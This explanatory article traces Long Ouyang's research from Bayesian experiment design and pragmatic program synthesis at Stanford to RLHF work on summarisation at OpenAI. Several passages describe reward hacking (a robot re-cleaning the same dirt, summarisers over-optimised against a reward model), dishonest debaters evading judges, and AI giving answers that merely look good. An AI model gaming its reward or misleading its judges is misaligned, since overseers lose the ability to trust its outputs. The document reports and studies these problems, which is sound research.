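# Long Ouyang: from cognitive science at Stanford to alignment research at OpenAI

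## Stanford research on learning and experiment design, to 2018

Long Ouyang is a cognitive scientist who earned a doctorate in psychology at Stanford University in 2015 and later became a research scientist at OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT. There Ouyang was first author of the 2022 paper on InstructGPT, a language model that OpenAI trained to follow instructions using people's judgements of its answers. Ouyang's earlier research at Stanford examined how people learn the meanings of words, how they learn from examples that a teacher has chosen, and how psychologists can tell which theory of human thinking is right. Ouyang therefore came to OpenAI with years of experience building mathematical models of human judgement and checking them against the answers of hundreds of participants.

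### Bayesian inference and probabilistic programs

Much of this research uses Bayesian inference, which means updating the probability of each hypothesis by how well it predicted the evidence. Suppose two hypotheses each start with a probability of one half, and an event occurs that had a probability of 0.8 under the first and 0.2 under the second. Multiplying each hypothesis's starting probability (its prior) by the probability of the event under that hypothesis, then rescaling the results to add up to one, gives updated probabilities (the posterior) of 0.8 and 0.2. If the event had been equally probable under both hypotheses, their probabilities would not have changed, and an experimenter wants to avoid that case.

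Psychologists use Bayes' rule in two ways. They can treat it as a theory of the mind, in which a person who watches a coin land heads again and again updates a guess about how the coin is weighted. They can also use it themselves to decide which of several theories of the mind to believe, given some data. Ouyang's work on experiment design combines the two, so that the psychologist's inference about the participant includes a model of the participant's inference about the coin.

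A probabilistic program makes random choices and so defines a probability distribution that a computer can analyze. *Practical optimal experiment design with probabilistic programs* (Ouyang, Tessler and colleagues, 2016) uses WebPPL, a small language for writing such programs that is embedded in JavaScript. In one example, the program counts the heads in four flips of a fair coin, given that there are at least two. Of the 16 equally likely outcomes, six have exactly two heads, four have three and one has four. That leaves 11 possible outcomes, so the probabilities are 6/11 for two heads, 4/11 for three and 1/11 for four. The programmer specifies only the flips and the condition, and a general-purpose inference routine computes the probabilities. The user can switch to a different routine without rewriting the model.

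### The doctorate and the word-learning experiments

*Curriculum Vitae of Noah D. Goodman* lists Ouyang as a doctoral student in psychology from 2010 to 2015. Ouyang's primary advisor was Noah Goodman, who builds computational models of reasoning and language. The other advisors were Michael C. Frank, who studies how children learn language, and James McClelland, a pioneer of neural-network models of the mind. The only description of the thesis, *The effect of learning on learning* (2015), in its Stanford catalogue entry is a joke in which Ouyang treats the heading "Abstract" as a question: "Somewhat, though I strive to provide concrete examples throughout."

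*Semantic Coherence Facilitates Distributional Learning of Word Meanings* (Ouyang, Boroditsky and Frank, 2012), published during Ouyang's doctoral years, examines how far people can learn a word's meaning only from the words around it. Computer models could do this, but experiments on people had given mixed results. The three researchers suspected that the experiments put participants at a disadvantage by using languages made up entirely of nonsense words, whereas real learners nearly always know some of the words they hear.

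They recruited 654 people online and played them sentences such as "cat and dax" or "car and wug". The second word was always nonsense. The first word came from one of two groups of three, and each group was paired with its own set of nonsense words. In the most helpful version, one group named animals and the other vehicles, so listeners could infer that a dax was probably an animal. In the least helpful version, the first words were nonsense too, and two other versions fell in between. Participants heard between 56 and 392 sentences. They then judged which sentences they had heard before, rated how similar the new words were in meaning, and chose a picture of an animal or a vehicle for each one. People who heard the version in which all the first words were familiar did better on all three tasks.

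Two follow-up experiments narrowed down the reason. For 157 participants, the first words were nonsense but followed a sound pattern, with one set beginning with "r" and the other with "z". For another 151, the first words were ordinary English words with no common theme, such as "shelf", "glove" and "rain". Neither group did detectably better than people who had heard only nonsense, so known words helped only when they were related in meaning. Part of the benefit came from memory, since familiar words are easier to remember, but a statistical analysis left some of the benefit unexplained. The result on sound is weaker, as Ouyang and colleagues partly conceded, because they tried only one sound pattern and an earlier study had found that infants could use a different one, the number of syllables. *Semantic Coherence Facilitates Distributional Learning* (Ouyang, Boroditsky and Frank, 2017),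 the journal version, appeared in *Cognitive Science*.

Knowing some words made it easier to learn others. That finding would fit the thesis title, but the catalogue entry does not show whether the thesis includes these experiments.

Ouyang seems to have stayed on as a postdoc after the doctorate. The alumni page of Goodman's laboratory, the Stanford CoCoLab, describes Ouyang as "graduate student and post-doc", but Goodman's CV does not list Ouyang as a postdoc. The two records probably do not conflict, because the CV also omits Andreas Stuhlmüller, whom the alumni page describes in the same words. Goodman may not have listed former students again as postdocs. Neither source gives dates for the postdoc.

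### Expected information gain

The experiment-design paper appeared in August 2016, after the thesis, and its other authors were Michael Henry Tessler, Daniel Ly and Goodman. It addresses the everyday problem of choosing a psychology experiment that can distinguish between two theories. There may be hundreds of possible experiments, and most researchers choose among them by intuition. They tend to favour experiments where one theory predicts "yes" and the other "no", even when a set of smaller differences in degree would settle the matter sooner.

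As a remedy, the statistician Dennis Lindley had proposed in 1956 to score every experiment by its expected information gain, which is how much its result is expected to shift one's beliefs about the competing theories. Few people used this method. Existing software either handled one narrow class of models or required users to supply their own measure of usefulness and algorithm. Ouyang and colleagues wanted a system in which the scientist only had to describe the problem.

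The scientist declares the theories, each written as a probabilistic program that takes an experiment and returns a probability for every possible response. Next come the experiments that could be run and the responses that could come back. The system then takes an experiment, imagines a response to it, works out by Bayesian inference what the scientist would believe after seeing that response, and measures how far this is from what the scientist believes now. It repeats this over the possible responses, averages the distances, and moves on to the next experiment. The experiment with the highest average wins. In symbols, the expected information gain of an experiment x is

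EIG(x) = Σ_y p(y; x) · D( P(M | x, y) ‖ P(M) )

Here P(M) is the prior over the theories, P(M | x, y) is the posterior after response y, and p(y; x) is the probability of that response. D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much two probability distributions differ. It is the average of ln(posterior/prior) over the theories, weighted by their posterior probabilities and measured in nats. If two theories start out equally probable, the maximum is ln 2, or about 0.69 nats, reached when the response shows for certain which theory is right.

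In the paper's running example, a participant sees four flips of a coin and predicts the fifth. Under the "fair coin" theory, people believe the coin is fair whatever they see, so they predict heads with probability 1/2. Under the "learned bias" theory, they start out considering every weighting of the coin equally likely and learn from the flips. Their probability of heads on the next flip is then the number of heads seen plus one, divided by the number of flips plus two, which is 5/6 after four heads.

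The usefulness of one participant's answer can be measured by how far it is expected to shift the probabilities of the two theories. If the two theories start out equally probable, the overall chance that the participant says heads is the average of 1/2 and 5/6, which is 2/3. Heads would raise the probability of the learned-bias theory from 1/2 to 5/8, a shift of about 0.032 nats. Tails, which has a chance of 1/3, would raise the probability of the fair-coin theory from 1/2 to 3/4, a shift of about 0.131 nats. Weighting each shift by its chance gives an expected gain of about 0.065 nats. For HHTT, the learned-bias theory gives heads a probability of (2 + 1)/(4 + 2), or 1/2, the same as the fair-coin theory, so no answer could tell the two apart and the expected gain is zero.

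The scientist has to choose how likely to consider each response. The figure of 0.065 uses the probabilities predicted by the theories themselves, which makes sense if one of them is true. Where every theory on the list might be wrong, Ouyang and colleagues suggested treating all responses as equally likely, which here raises the figure to about 0.081. With either choice, the formula measures only how far beliefs will move among the theories on the list, and they can move a long way towards a bad theory if the alternative is worse.

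### Two tests with human participants

For the first test the researchers added a third theory, the "Markov coin", in which people think the coin has some tendency to switch between heads and tails and learn how strong that tendency is. The system rated HHHH above HHHT, although HHHT looks ideal because each theory makes a different prediction after it. The learned-bias theory predicts that heads is more likely, the Markov theory predicts that tails is more likely, and the fair-coin theory's prediction is in between. After HHHH, the learned-bias and Markov theories both predict heads with a probability of around 0.8, but the fair-coin prediction is so different from theirs that HHHH is the better experiment overall. The ranking also depended on sample size, with HTHT and HHHT changing places after 12 participants.

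The researchers then tested all 16 sequences with 351 people, assigned at random so that each sequence had at least 20. For each sequence, they compared the expected gain with the actual gain, which is how far people's answers shifted the probabilities of the theories. They did this for three sets of theories: fair and bias, bias and Markov, and all three together. The lowest of the three correlations between expected and actual gain was 0.857.

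This is a strong result, though the first contest makes the method look slightly better than it is. For the six of its 16 sequences that have two heads and two tails, the fair-coin and learned-bias theories make identical predictions, so the expected and actual gain must both be zero whatever people answer. In the other two contests the theories never make identical predictions, and the correlations were nearly as high.

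The second test concerned a famous 1978 experiment by the psychologists Douglas Medin and Marguerite Schaffer on how people sort things into categories. According to the exemplar theory, people remember every example they have met and compare a new object with all of them, while according to the prototype theory they keep only an average for each category. Medin and Schaffer used objects with four two-valued features (colour, shape, size and number), which can be written as strings of ones and zeros. Participants learned to sort nine objects into two categories, five in A and four in B, and then sorted all 16 possible objects without feedback. The results favoured the exemplar theory, and many later researchers reused the design.

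Medin and Schaffer had built it around one contrast. The object 1110 is nearer to the average A, 1111, than 1010 is, so the prototype theory predicts that 1110 should be easier to learn. But 1110 differs by one feature from two of the Bs and only one of the other As, while 1010 differs by one feature from two As and no Bs, so the exemplar theory predicts that 1010 should be easier. The contrast is clever, but it involves only two of the 16 objects, and the theories make much the same predictions about most of the others.

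Ouyang and colleagues computed the expected gain of all 933 designs that met Medin and Schaffer's own constraints. The classic design ranked near the bottom third. They then ran the classic design and the top-ranked design with 60 participants each.

| | Medin and Schaffer's design | Top-ranked design |
|---|---|---|
| Training objects in category A | 1110, 1010, 1011, 1101, 0111 | 0001, 0011, 1100, 1110, 1111 |
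| Training objects in category B | 1100, 0110, 0001, 0000 | 0100, 0110, 1000, 1010 |
| Expected gain, one participant | 0.03 nats | 0.08 nats |
| Mean actual gain, one participant | 0.026 nats | 0.15 nats |
| Participants needed to reach the maximum gain | about 30 | about 10 |

The top-ranked design performed better than predicted and reached the same conclusion at a third of the cost. But only two of the 933 designs were tested with real participants, so the result confirms the system's ordering of those two, not its ranking of the designs between them. The forecast for the better design was also off by a factor of nearly two.

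### The 2018 software and its limits

Two years later, the same four researchers gave the system its own name and presented it to cognitive scientists in *webppl-oed* (Ouyang, Tessler and colleagues, 2018), which marked Ouyang and Tessler as equal contributors. The paper reported the same two tests on the same data. The changes were mostly practical. The code was now public, and the paper printed both sets of training objects in full. It also addressed a concern that might have put off many psychologists, that the system was only for people who think the mind is Bayesian. The system's comparison between theories is Bayesian, but the theories need not be, and neither the exemplar nor the prototype theory is. Even a theory that predicts one exact answer can be used if the user adds random noise to its prediction.

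Ouyang and colleagues acknowledged that their software did not scale to very large sets of experiments or responses. It also planned a single experiment in advance, whereas many real studies choose each question based on the previous answer. The team had only preliminary work to report on that kind of study. They stressed that the tool complements scientists rather than replacing them, since people still have to think of the theories and devise the kind of experiment that might distinguish them.

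### Later work on the cost of the computation

The averaging makes the method hard to scale. For each experiment, the computer must simulate many responses and run Bayesian inference again for each one. Foster, Jankowiak and colleagues (2019) showed how slow this is in *Variational Bayesian Optimal Experimental Design*, which Goodman co-wrote. With the usual method, nested sampling, the error shrinks at best with the cube root of the amount of computation, so one more decimal place of accuracy takes a thousand times as much computation. They instead trained an approximation once and reused it for every simulated response, which reduces that factor to a hundred. If the approximation cannot match the true distribution, however, some of their estimators settle on a slightly wrong answer. They built the methods into Pyro, a newer probabilistic programming language from Goodman's circle. *Identifying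 Informative Environments for Cognition Parameter Inference via Bayesian Experimental Design* (2026) brings the same substitution back to psychology, replacing exact inference with a single pass through a neural network to rank environments for studying a person's thinking.

*BoxingGym* (Gandhi, Li and colleagues, 2025), also from Goodman's laboratory, tested whether language models could choose the experiments. It gave them ten simulated scientific problems and compared the expected information gain of each experiment they chose with that of the best of 100 random ones. GPT-4o came closest to this benchmark, but every model struggled. Letting a model write its own probabilistic programs did not reliably help, partly because it tended to choose equations that were too simple. These models are now old, and their scores are a poor guide to how current models would perform.

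Kriz, Berthon and colleagues reported a more encouraging result in October 2026 in *Amortizing Sequential Experimental Design in Reasoning LLMs*. They built on Deep Adaptive Design, a 2021 method that does the heavy computation during training, when a program practises on simulated experiments until it can choose the next question directly from the answers so far. They applied this method to a small language model playing Twenty Questions. During training, a larger model estimated how likely "yes", "no" and "maybe" would be for each of 200 animals, and the small model earned a reward equal to the expected information gain of its question. Once trained, the small model took 38.9 seconds a game. A system that recalculated the gain at every turn took 2,376 seconds, 61 times as long, and found the answer less often in most categories.

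A model trained the same way on medical versions of the game also asked better questions in simulated consultations. In specialties it had not trained on, the share of correct diagnoses rose from 84.8% to 90.2%, though the margin of error is wide because there were only 92 cases.

The method still depends on someone listing the right possibilities. When Kriz and colleagues trained a model only on mammals, the question "Is it a mammal?" had almost no value, because the answer would be the same for every animal on the list. When later tested on animals of all kinds, that model did worse on the non-mammals than a model without such training.

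## A grant to make computers infer what people mean, 2015 to 2018

In 2015 Ouyang won a grant to apply the psychology of language to AI safety. It came from the first AI safety grants programme of the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with the risks of powerful technologies. According to the 2015 announcement, *$11M AI safety research program launched*, the institute chose 37 teams from nearly 300 applicants and planned to give them about $7 million, donated by Elon Musk and the Open Philanthropy Project. The institute's page for the grant, *Democratizing Programming*, lists a recommended amount of $99,750 for Ouyang, roughly half the average for a team. It gives Ouyang's affiliation as Theiss Research, a non-profit research organisation, rather than Stanford.

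### Literal and helpful computers

The project was about program synthesis, in which a computer writes a program from a description of the goal, such as a few examples. In the slides for a talk, *Valid programming with pragmatic program synthesis*, Ouyang (2017) compared two ways of getting a computer to work out a 15% tip. A programmer can write out the steps, adding up the prices and multiplying by 0.15, or a user can give the answers for two bills (15 for items costing 90 and 10, and 30 for items costing 50, 50 and 100) and let the computer find a program that produces them. Ouyang favoured the second because it leaves less room for error and lets people who cannot program produce code.

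A few examples fit many different programs. Synthesis systems still typically return the first one they find and leave the user to add examples if it is wrong, as *Towards Bottom-Up Enumeration in miniKanren via Pruning and Memoization* (2026) notes. Ouyang's project summary called such systems "truthful rather than helpful". Asked for a word that starts with the letter a, a synthesizer might return "a". A person would infer more from the request by considering why someone would phrase it that way. Linguists call this reasoning pragmatics. Ouyang proposed to build it into a synthesizer by giving the software a model of how users choose examples.

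The slides connect this to a safety problem that Ouyang called validity, or "Did I build the right system?" A system can meet its formal requirements and still do something nobody wanted. For example, a robot told to clean up as much dirt as possible might pick up one patch, put it down and pick it up again. Ouyang gave the talk on 5 January 2017 at a workshop for the institute's grant winners. The programme, which Conn (2017) published in *Beneficial AI 2017*, lists it in a session on control and uncertainty. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher then at OpenAI, also spoke in that session.

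Ouyang's clearest personal statement about AI safety comes from an interview by the institute's Tucker Davey. Ouyang expected AI systems to take instructions from human operators and thought it important that they "understand what the operators mean, as opposed to merely what they say". Davey published this in *How to Design AIs That Understand What Humans Want* (August 2017). The same text now appears on the institute's profile of Ouyang, Kumar's *AI Researcher Long Ouyang*, dated September 2016, so the quotation can look a year older than it probably is.

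That is the only sentence Davey quotes from Ouyang in the article. Davey, writing for the institute, also warns that systems that take commands too literally could bankrupt a city or bomb an ally, and calls the communication gap between people and computers one of the central problems in AI safety. Ouyang's slides and the two papers that followed do not discuss war or finance, and their examples are about tips, dirt and short pieces of text. Ouyang may well have shared the institute's larger worries, but the quotation is too short to show it.

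### Three odd examples

Davey describes a test in which Ouyang gave people the strings A, AAA and AAAAA and asked them to work out the rule. A person would probably answer "an odd number of As". A literal learner checks only whether a rule allows the examples. Both "an odd number of As" and "any number of As" allow all three, so if the two rules start out equally probable, they remain equally probable.

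Bayesian inference can tell them apart if the learner also considers how the examples were chosen, because the absence of AA and AAAA then counts as evidence. Suppose the strings can have from one to six As, and someone picks three examples at random, each from all the strings that fit the rule. Under the "odd" rule only three strings fit, so the probability of getting these examples is (1/3)³, or 1/27. Under "any number" all six fit, so the probability is (1/6)³, or 1/216. The examples therefore favour "odd" by 8 to 1, which raises its probability from 1/2 to 8/9.

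This calculation is a simplification, because teachers do not pick examples at random. It would give the same 8 to 1 if the three examples were A, A and A, which nobody would choose to teach the rule. A model of teaching also has to account for which examples a helpful person would pick.

### How people teach a pattern

Ouyang and Frank (2017) studied that question in *Pedagogical learning*, which credits the institute's grant programme. Michael Frank had been one of Ouyang's advisors at Stanford. Pedagogical learning means learning on the assumption that a helpful teacher chose the examples. In an earlier experiment by Goodman and two colleagues, people taught others the position of a rectangle by marking points inside or outside it, and they tended to put the points near the corners. This helped learners only if they knew that someone had chosen the points to be helpful. Learners who thought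 the same points were random did worse.

Ouyang and Frank studied how people teach something more complicated, using regular expressions, a compact notation for patterns in text. Programmers use it to search documents or to check that a form contains a valid postcode. The researchers recruited 40 people online and excluded one who might have taken part twice. Most of the remaining 39 had never programmed, so the researchers described four patterns in plain English: at least three lowercase a's and nothing else, exactly five digits, any string ending in "s", and any string that begins with [ and ends with ]. To teach each pattern to a friend, participants wrote as many examples as they liked and marked each one as fitting or not fitting.

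They gave between one and 13 examples per pattern and marked 6.6% of them wrongly. Many gave similar strings in pairs. For example, one person taught the bracket pattern with [dog], [cat] and [123], following each with the same string without brackets to show what didn't fit. To measure this habit, the researchers put two strings in the same cluster if a couple of single-character changes would turn one into the other. Each set of examples had 3.27 clusters on average, compared with about five expected by chance. Clusters also tended to start with a string that fitted the pattern (102 did and 28 did not).

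This matters for machine learning because many algorithms assume training examples are independent random draws, and these were not. A near miss such as "dog" after "[dog]" shows exactly what the rule requires. The teachers in the rectangle experiment had not made such pairs, so people may teach complicated ideas differently from simple ones. The researchers then showed each set of examples to ten other people. Many worked out the pattern from just a few, but the sets varied a lot in quality, and some learners found rules nobody had intended, such as digits in increasing order.

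### A learner, a teacher and a better learner

To let a computer exploit such examples, Ouyang and Frank built three models, each using the one before it. The first is a literal learner, L₀, which receives a set of examples c and gives each possible pattern r a probability:

P_L₀(r | c) ∝ P(r) · P(c | r)

The sign ∝ means "is proportional to". P(r) is the prior, which favours short patterns. P(c | r) falls with every example the pattern mislabels, and the parameter β sets how fast. The literal learner assumes the strings themselves are random, so it learns nothing from the teacher's choice of strings.

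The second model is a teacher, T₁, which starts from a pattern and gives each possible set of examples a probability:

P_T₁(c; r) ∝ [P(c) · P_L₀(r | c)]^α

P(c) is higher for small sets of short, correctly labelled examples, because long ones take effort. The other term is the probability that the literal learner would infer the right pattern from those examples. The exponent α, which is at least 1, sets how strongly the teacher prefers the best sets over good ones.

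The third model is the pedagogical learner, L₁. It keeps the literal learner's prior but asks how likely the teacher would have been to choose these examples for each pattern:

P_L₁(r | c) ∝ P(r) · P_T₁(c; r)

The same reasoning works for language, and Ouyang's slides illustrate it with the phrase "the one with glasses". The usual version of the example has three faces: one bare, one with glasses, and one with glasses and a hat. On hearing "glasses", a literal listener gives the second and third faces a probability of 1/2 each. But a speaker who meant the third face could have said "hat", which fits only that face. With α = 1 and no penalty for using any word, that speaker would say "glasses" only a third of the time, while a speaker who meant the second face would always say it, because no other word is accurate. A pragmatic listener therefore compares 1 with 1/3 and gives the second face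 a probability of 3/4. With α = 3 the probability is 0.9, the figure on Ouyang's slide.

### Why it was only a proof of concept

Ouyang and Frank tested both learners on the examples people had written. In one favourable setting of α and β, the pedagogical learner gave the right pattern a probability of 0.8, compared with 0.25 for the literal learner. In the least favourable settings, the two did equally well. But each test had only three candidate patterns, the right one and two the researchers had made up.

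| Pattern taught | First wrong candidate | Second wrong candidate |
|---|---|---|
| At least three lowercase a's | At least six lowercase a's | One or more a's in either case |
| Exactly five digits | Any five characters | One or more digits |
| Ends in "s" | Contains an "s" | Contains a lowercase letter |
| Begins with [ and ends with ] | Begins with [ | Ends with ] |

A learner that ignored the examples and gave the three candidates equal weight would score 0.33. The literal learner scored only 0.25, probably because it preferred short patterns. For both the digits and the brackets, the two wrong candidates are shorter than the right one. The rise to 0.8 is therefore partly due to a low starting score.

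The teacher model also simplified how people taught. Its formula did not depend on the order of the examples or their similarity to each other, so the pedagogical learner made no direct use of the clusters the study had found. The researchers considered only sets of examples that people had written, not every set a teacher might give, and they collected new sets for the wrong candidates.

They took these shortcuts because the calculation is nested. For every candidate pattern, the pedagogical learner has to run the teacher model, which runs the literal learner on every set of examples the teacher might have given. The amount of computation soon becomes impractical as the number of patterns grows. Ouyang and Frank thought that neural networks might need less computation, and *Generating Pragmatic Examples to Train Neural Program Synthesizers* (2023) later used that approach. They also suspected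 that a wrongly labelled example would mislead the pedagogical learner more than the literal one, because the pedagogical learner relies more on the teacher.

Other researchers have since shown that the idea helps real users, at least when the set of possible programs is small. In *Program Synthesis with Pragmatic Communication*, Pu, Ellis and colleagues (2020) built a synthesizer on a similar chain of models for 17,976 programs that draw patterns on a seven-by-seven grid. Their 48 participants communicated more efficiently with it than with a literal version. Vaithilingam, Pu and Glassman (2023) returned to regular expressions in *The Usability of Pragmatic Communication in Regular Expression Synthesis*. When their 30 participants could give only examples that fitted the pattern, they succeeded 95% of the time with the pragmatic system and 51% with the literal one. The researchers limited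 the system to 350 patterns of zeros and ones to keep it fast enough.

### Searching a much larger space

Ouyang's January 2017 slides set out the tasks of modeling how people produce examples and searching the enormous range of possible patterns. Ouyang (2018) tackled the search in the sole-authored paper *Bayesian Inference of Regular Expressions from Human-Generated Example Strings*. The paper does not credit the institute's grant, but the slides had listed the work as in progress.

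Most patterns conflict with the examples, so trying them at random would be impractical. Ouyang's program, written in WebPPL, instead builds a grammar (a set of rules for producing strings) from the examples that fit. Given "ab", it adds one rule that writes an a and another that writes a b. Given "abb", it can reuse the first rule but must add a new one that writes a b and then continues, which allows any number of b's. The result is the pattern "an a followed by one or more b's". At each step the program chooses at random whether to reuse a rule or make a new one, so repeated runs produce many candidates. It discards any that allow an example marked as not fitting.

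The program then scores the candidates, favouring short patterns that make the examples probable, by the same reasoning as in the 8-to-1 calculation. The string "abababab" fits both "ab, repeated" and "any mixture of a's and b's". If a grammar's rules are equally likely at every step, the string has a probability of 1/16 under the first pattern and 1/65,536 under the second, so the first explains it far better.

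Ouyang tested the program on the examples from the 2017 study, in which people had found the right pattern in 48% of the sets. The program's ten best guesses included the right pattern 92% of the time on sets where most people had succeeded, and 80% of the time on sets where most had failed. Having ten guesses gave the program an advantage, but Ouyang reported that it did better than people even on its first guess. He acknowledged that the comparison is still loose because people consider a wider range of rules, such as "the word has to be a mammal". The program often took less than 30 seconds but sometimes as long as three minutes, which is too slow for interactive use.

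In one case, a teacher gave eight long strings to convey "ends in s". No human learner worked out the rule, but the program identified it with near certainty. In another, a teacher used five examples for the bracket pattern, repeatedly taking a string that fitted the rule and changing it just enough to break it. Nine out of ten people understood. The program ranked the right answer 31st, with a probability of 0.001, and its first choice was "any character followed by hello]".

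Ouyang argued that people recognised the teacher's strategy and the program could not, because it did not assume that anyone had chosen the examples to be helpful. The program also could not start from a set containing only near misses, because it needed strings that fitted the pattern to build a grammar. Ouyang left using such teaching strategies to future work, so the 2018 program still lacked the model of the user that the grant had proposed.

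## Human feedback at OpenAI: summaries, books and critiques, 2020 to 2022

Ouyang moved from Stanford to OpenAI between mid-2018 and the end of 2019, though the exact date is undocumented. A paper from July 2018 still lists Ouyang at Stanford, but Barnes, Christiano and colleagues name Ouyang in *Writeup* as one of four main researchers on an OpenAI project that ran through the second half of 2019. Ouyang's first OpenAI paper followed in September 2020.

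In *Safety at OpenAI*, a talk from April 2019, Geoffrey Irving said the company was "actively trying to hire social scientists" (Irving, 2019). Irving worked on debate and human feedback in OpenAI's Reflection team, which studied how AI systems could learn what people want by asking them. Such methods depend on how well people judge the answers, so Irving wanted researchers who could run experiments on people. Ouyang had run such experiments for years, though no source connects the move to OpenAI with this recruitment.

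### Debates about physics

The 2019 project studied scalable oversight, or ways to supervise AI on tasks that people find hard to judge unaided. Barnes and colleagues illustrated the problem with the example of a physicist who is paid more when an answer looks good to a layperson, and so has little reason to give a correct one. An AI system that is better at physics than its trainers would have the same incentive.

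They proposed debate as a remedy. Two people who understood a question argued in front of a judge who did not, one honestly defending the right answer and the other defending a wrong one. The questions came from a book of physics puzzles, such as whether the water level changes when a floating ice cube with an air bubble in it melts. The team wanted judges to pick the right answer more than 90% of the time after at most ten minutes of reading.

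Free-form debates did not work reliably, even with clever judges who spent about an hour on them. The dishonest debater dodged questions and changed the subject. When Barnes and colleagues made each round focus on a single disputed claim, dishonest debaters used vague wording and later claimed to have meant whatever suited them. The team then added cross-examination, in which a debater can question several copies of the opponent that cannot confer, so copies that improvise will contradict each other. This seemed to help, but the team still had no answer to a long argument with a small flaw that the honest debater could not find.

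### Training a model on people's preferences

Irving later left for DeepMind, and Paul Christiano took over the team. Christiano worked at OpenAI from 2017 to 2021 and led its research on alignment, the work of making AI systems do what people intend. OpenAI named him to its foundation's board in September 2026, according to Axios' *OpenAI adds AI safety official to its board* (2026).

The team's main method was reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). It trains a reward model on human comparisons to predict which of two outputs people would prefer, then trains another model to produce outputs that the reward model scores highly. In *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*, Christiano recalls that before 2017 most machine-learning researchers thought human judgements were too expensive to train on. Christiano expected RLHF to have problems on tasks that people cannot judge, but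 thought few would work on those problems until someone had built the basic version.

*Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020) applied RLHF to summaries of Reddit posts. The usual approach was supervised learning, which trains a model to imitate summaries written by people. This training doesn't distinguish serious mistakes from trivial ones, so inventing a fact may be penalized no more than choosing a different synonym. It also teaches the model to copy bad summaries along with good ones.

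The researchers started with models built like GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 large language model, and trained them to imitate the summaries that Reddit users had written of their own posts. Paid labellers then read posts with two summaries each and chose the better one, producing 64,832 comparisons.

In an earlier OpenAI project, labellers had preferred summaries that copied chunks of the original, which was not what the researchers wanted. For *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, the researchers trained the labellers, answered their questions in a shared chat room and gave them regular feedback. Labellers agreed with researchers 77% of the time, about as often as researchers agreed with each other (73%). The reward model therefore learned a fairly consistent standard set by the researchers. The paper acknowledges that this would be inappropriate where people disagree about what a good answer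 is, and recommends involving the groups affected.

The next step was to fit the reward model by minimising this loss:

loss(r_θ) = −E[ log σ( r_θ(x, y_i) − r_θ(x, y_{1−i}) ) ]

Here x is the post, y_i is the summary the labeller preferred and y_{1−i} is the other one. The reward model r_θ, with adjustable parameters θ, gives each summary a score, and E is the average over all the comparisons. The function σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) turns the difference between the scores into a probability. If the preferred summary scores one point higher, the labeller's choice has a probability of 0.73 and the loss is 0.31. If it scores one point lower, the probability is 0.27 and the loss is 1.31. Reducing the loss therefore pushes the scores towards the labellers' order.

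Finally, a reinforcement-learning algorithm adjusted the summarising model to earn a higher reward:

R(x, y) = r_θ(x, y) − β log[ π_RL(y | x) / π_SFT(y | x) ]

π_RL(y | x) is the probability that the model in training writes summary y, and π_SFT(y | x) is the probability that the starting model would have written it. The second term is a penalty for drifting away from the starting model, and β sets its strength. It stops the model from settling on one style of output, and it keeps the summaries close to the kind the reward model has seen. Averaged over the model's summaries, the logarithm is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the same measure that Ouyang had used to score experiments.

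The ideal solution also looks familiar. The average reward is highest when

π(y | x) ∝ π_SFT(y | x) · exp( r_θ(x, y) / β )

This has the form of Bayesian inference, with the starting model as the prior. Suppose the starting model is equally likely to write two summaries, and the reward model scores one a point higher. With β = 0.5, the ideal model would write the higher-scoring summary about 7 times as often as the other, and with β = 0.25, about 55 times as often. Real training only approximates this, but the example shows why a small β requires a lot of trust in the reward model.

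### Better summaries, up to a point

People preferred summaries from a 1.3-billion-parameter model trained this way to the Reddit users' own summaries 61% of the time. For a supervised model ten times larger, the figure was 43%. A 6.7-billion-parameter model trained with feedback did even better, and also wrote good summaries of news articles without training on news.

Some of the improvement came from length, because the models trained with feedback wrote longer summaries, which can cover more of a post. When Stiennon and colleagues corrected for length, the preference for their models' summaries over the Reddit ones fell by about five percentage points, to about 65% for the larger model. Length also explained about a third of the larger model's lead over the supervised model of the same size.

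A harder objection is that the supervised models had learned from whatever summaries Reddit users had written. Careful summaries by trained labellers might have closed much of the gap. The researchers could not collect enough of them to find out, because the comparisons alone had taken labellers thousands of hours.

They tested what happens when a model is optimised too hard for reward. Using an earlier reward model, they trained a series of summarisers with different penalties for drifting from the starting model. Light optimisation produced summaries that people liked more, but with further optimisation people liked them less than the reward model predicted, and eventually its scores ran opposite to human preferences. Ouyang's 2017 slides included an example of the same fault, a cleaning robot that picks up the same dirt again and again.

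The reward model had learned from a limited set of comparisons and made some errors. When labellers improved a summary by making it shorter, other people preferred the new version 76.4% of the time, but the reward model scored it higher only 62.6% of the time. The reward model was still a better target than ROUGE, a standard automatic measure based on word overlap with a human summary. Optimising for ROUGE stopped improving the summaries sooner, and at a much lower quality.

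A note in the paper describes the work as a joint project of the Reflection team, which Christiano led. Ouyang, Jeff Wu, Daniel Ziegler and Nisan Stiennon were listed in random order, so Ouyang's second place does not indicate the size of the contribution. Wu and Ouyang shared the main credit on the team's next paper. Ryan Lowe, a full-time contributor for most of the project, later headed the effort to use RLHF in OpenAI's products, which led to InstructGPT.

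### Did RLHF make AI safer?

Stiennon and colleagues wrote that they were motivated partly by longer-term worries about AI. A made-up fact in a summary is easy to spot and does little harm, but they expected the mistakes of more powerful systems to be subtler and more dangerous. They also warned that the same technique could train models to manipulate people.

Critics in the AI safety community later worried that RLHF speeds up the development of dangerous systems by making AI more useful. One reader of *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* argued that most of ChatGPT's success came from RLHF, and that its effect on competition was comparable to about $10 billion of extra investment in AI. Christiano replied that ChatGPT became popular because it was conversational and easy to use, and that supervised training on good dialogues would have had much the same effect. Christiano guessed that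 their own work on RLHF and early language models had sped up the arrival of powerful AI by perhaps a few days.

The disagreement is partly about whether someone else would soon have done the same work. Christiano thought so, which makes both the harm and the commercial benefit of OpenAI's early start look smaller. But the safety benefit he claims also depends on RLHF arriving early enough for researchers to study its failures and build on it. His case is strongest if they used that time to work on tasks people cannot easily judge, as Ouyang and Wu did next.

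### Summarising a book that the judge has not read

Checking a summary of a novel requires reading the novel, which takes a labeller far longer than the few minutes needed to check a summary of a Reddit post. In *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback*, Wu, Ouyang and colleagues (2021) avoided this problem by breaking the task into smaller ones. A simple program cuts the book into passages, and the model summarises each one. The program then joins the summaries and the model summarises the result, repeating this until one summary covers the whole book. If each round makes the text eight times shorter, three rounds reduce a novel of 100,000 words to about 200. The model's input also includes earlier summaries from the same round, which provide the story so far.

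At every stage, labellers compared each summary with the short text it summarised, and the researchers trained the model with RLHF much as before. Collecting feedback on whole books instead would have cost over 50 times as much per judgement.

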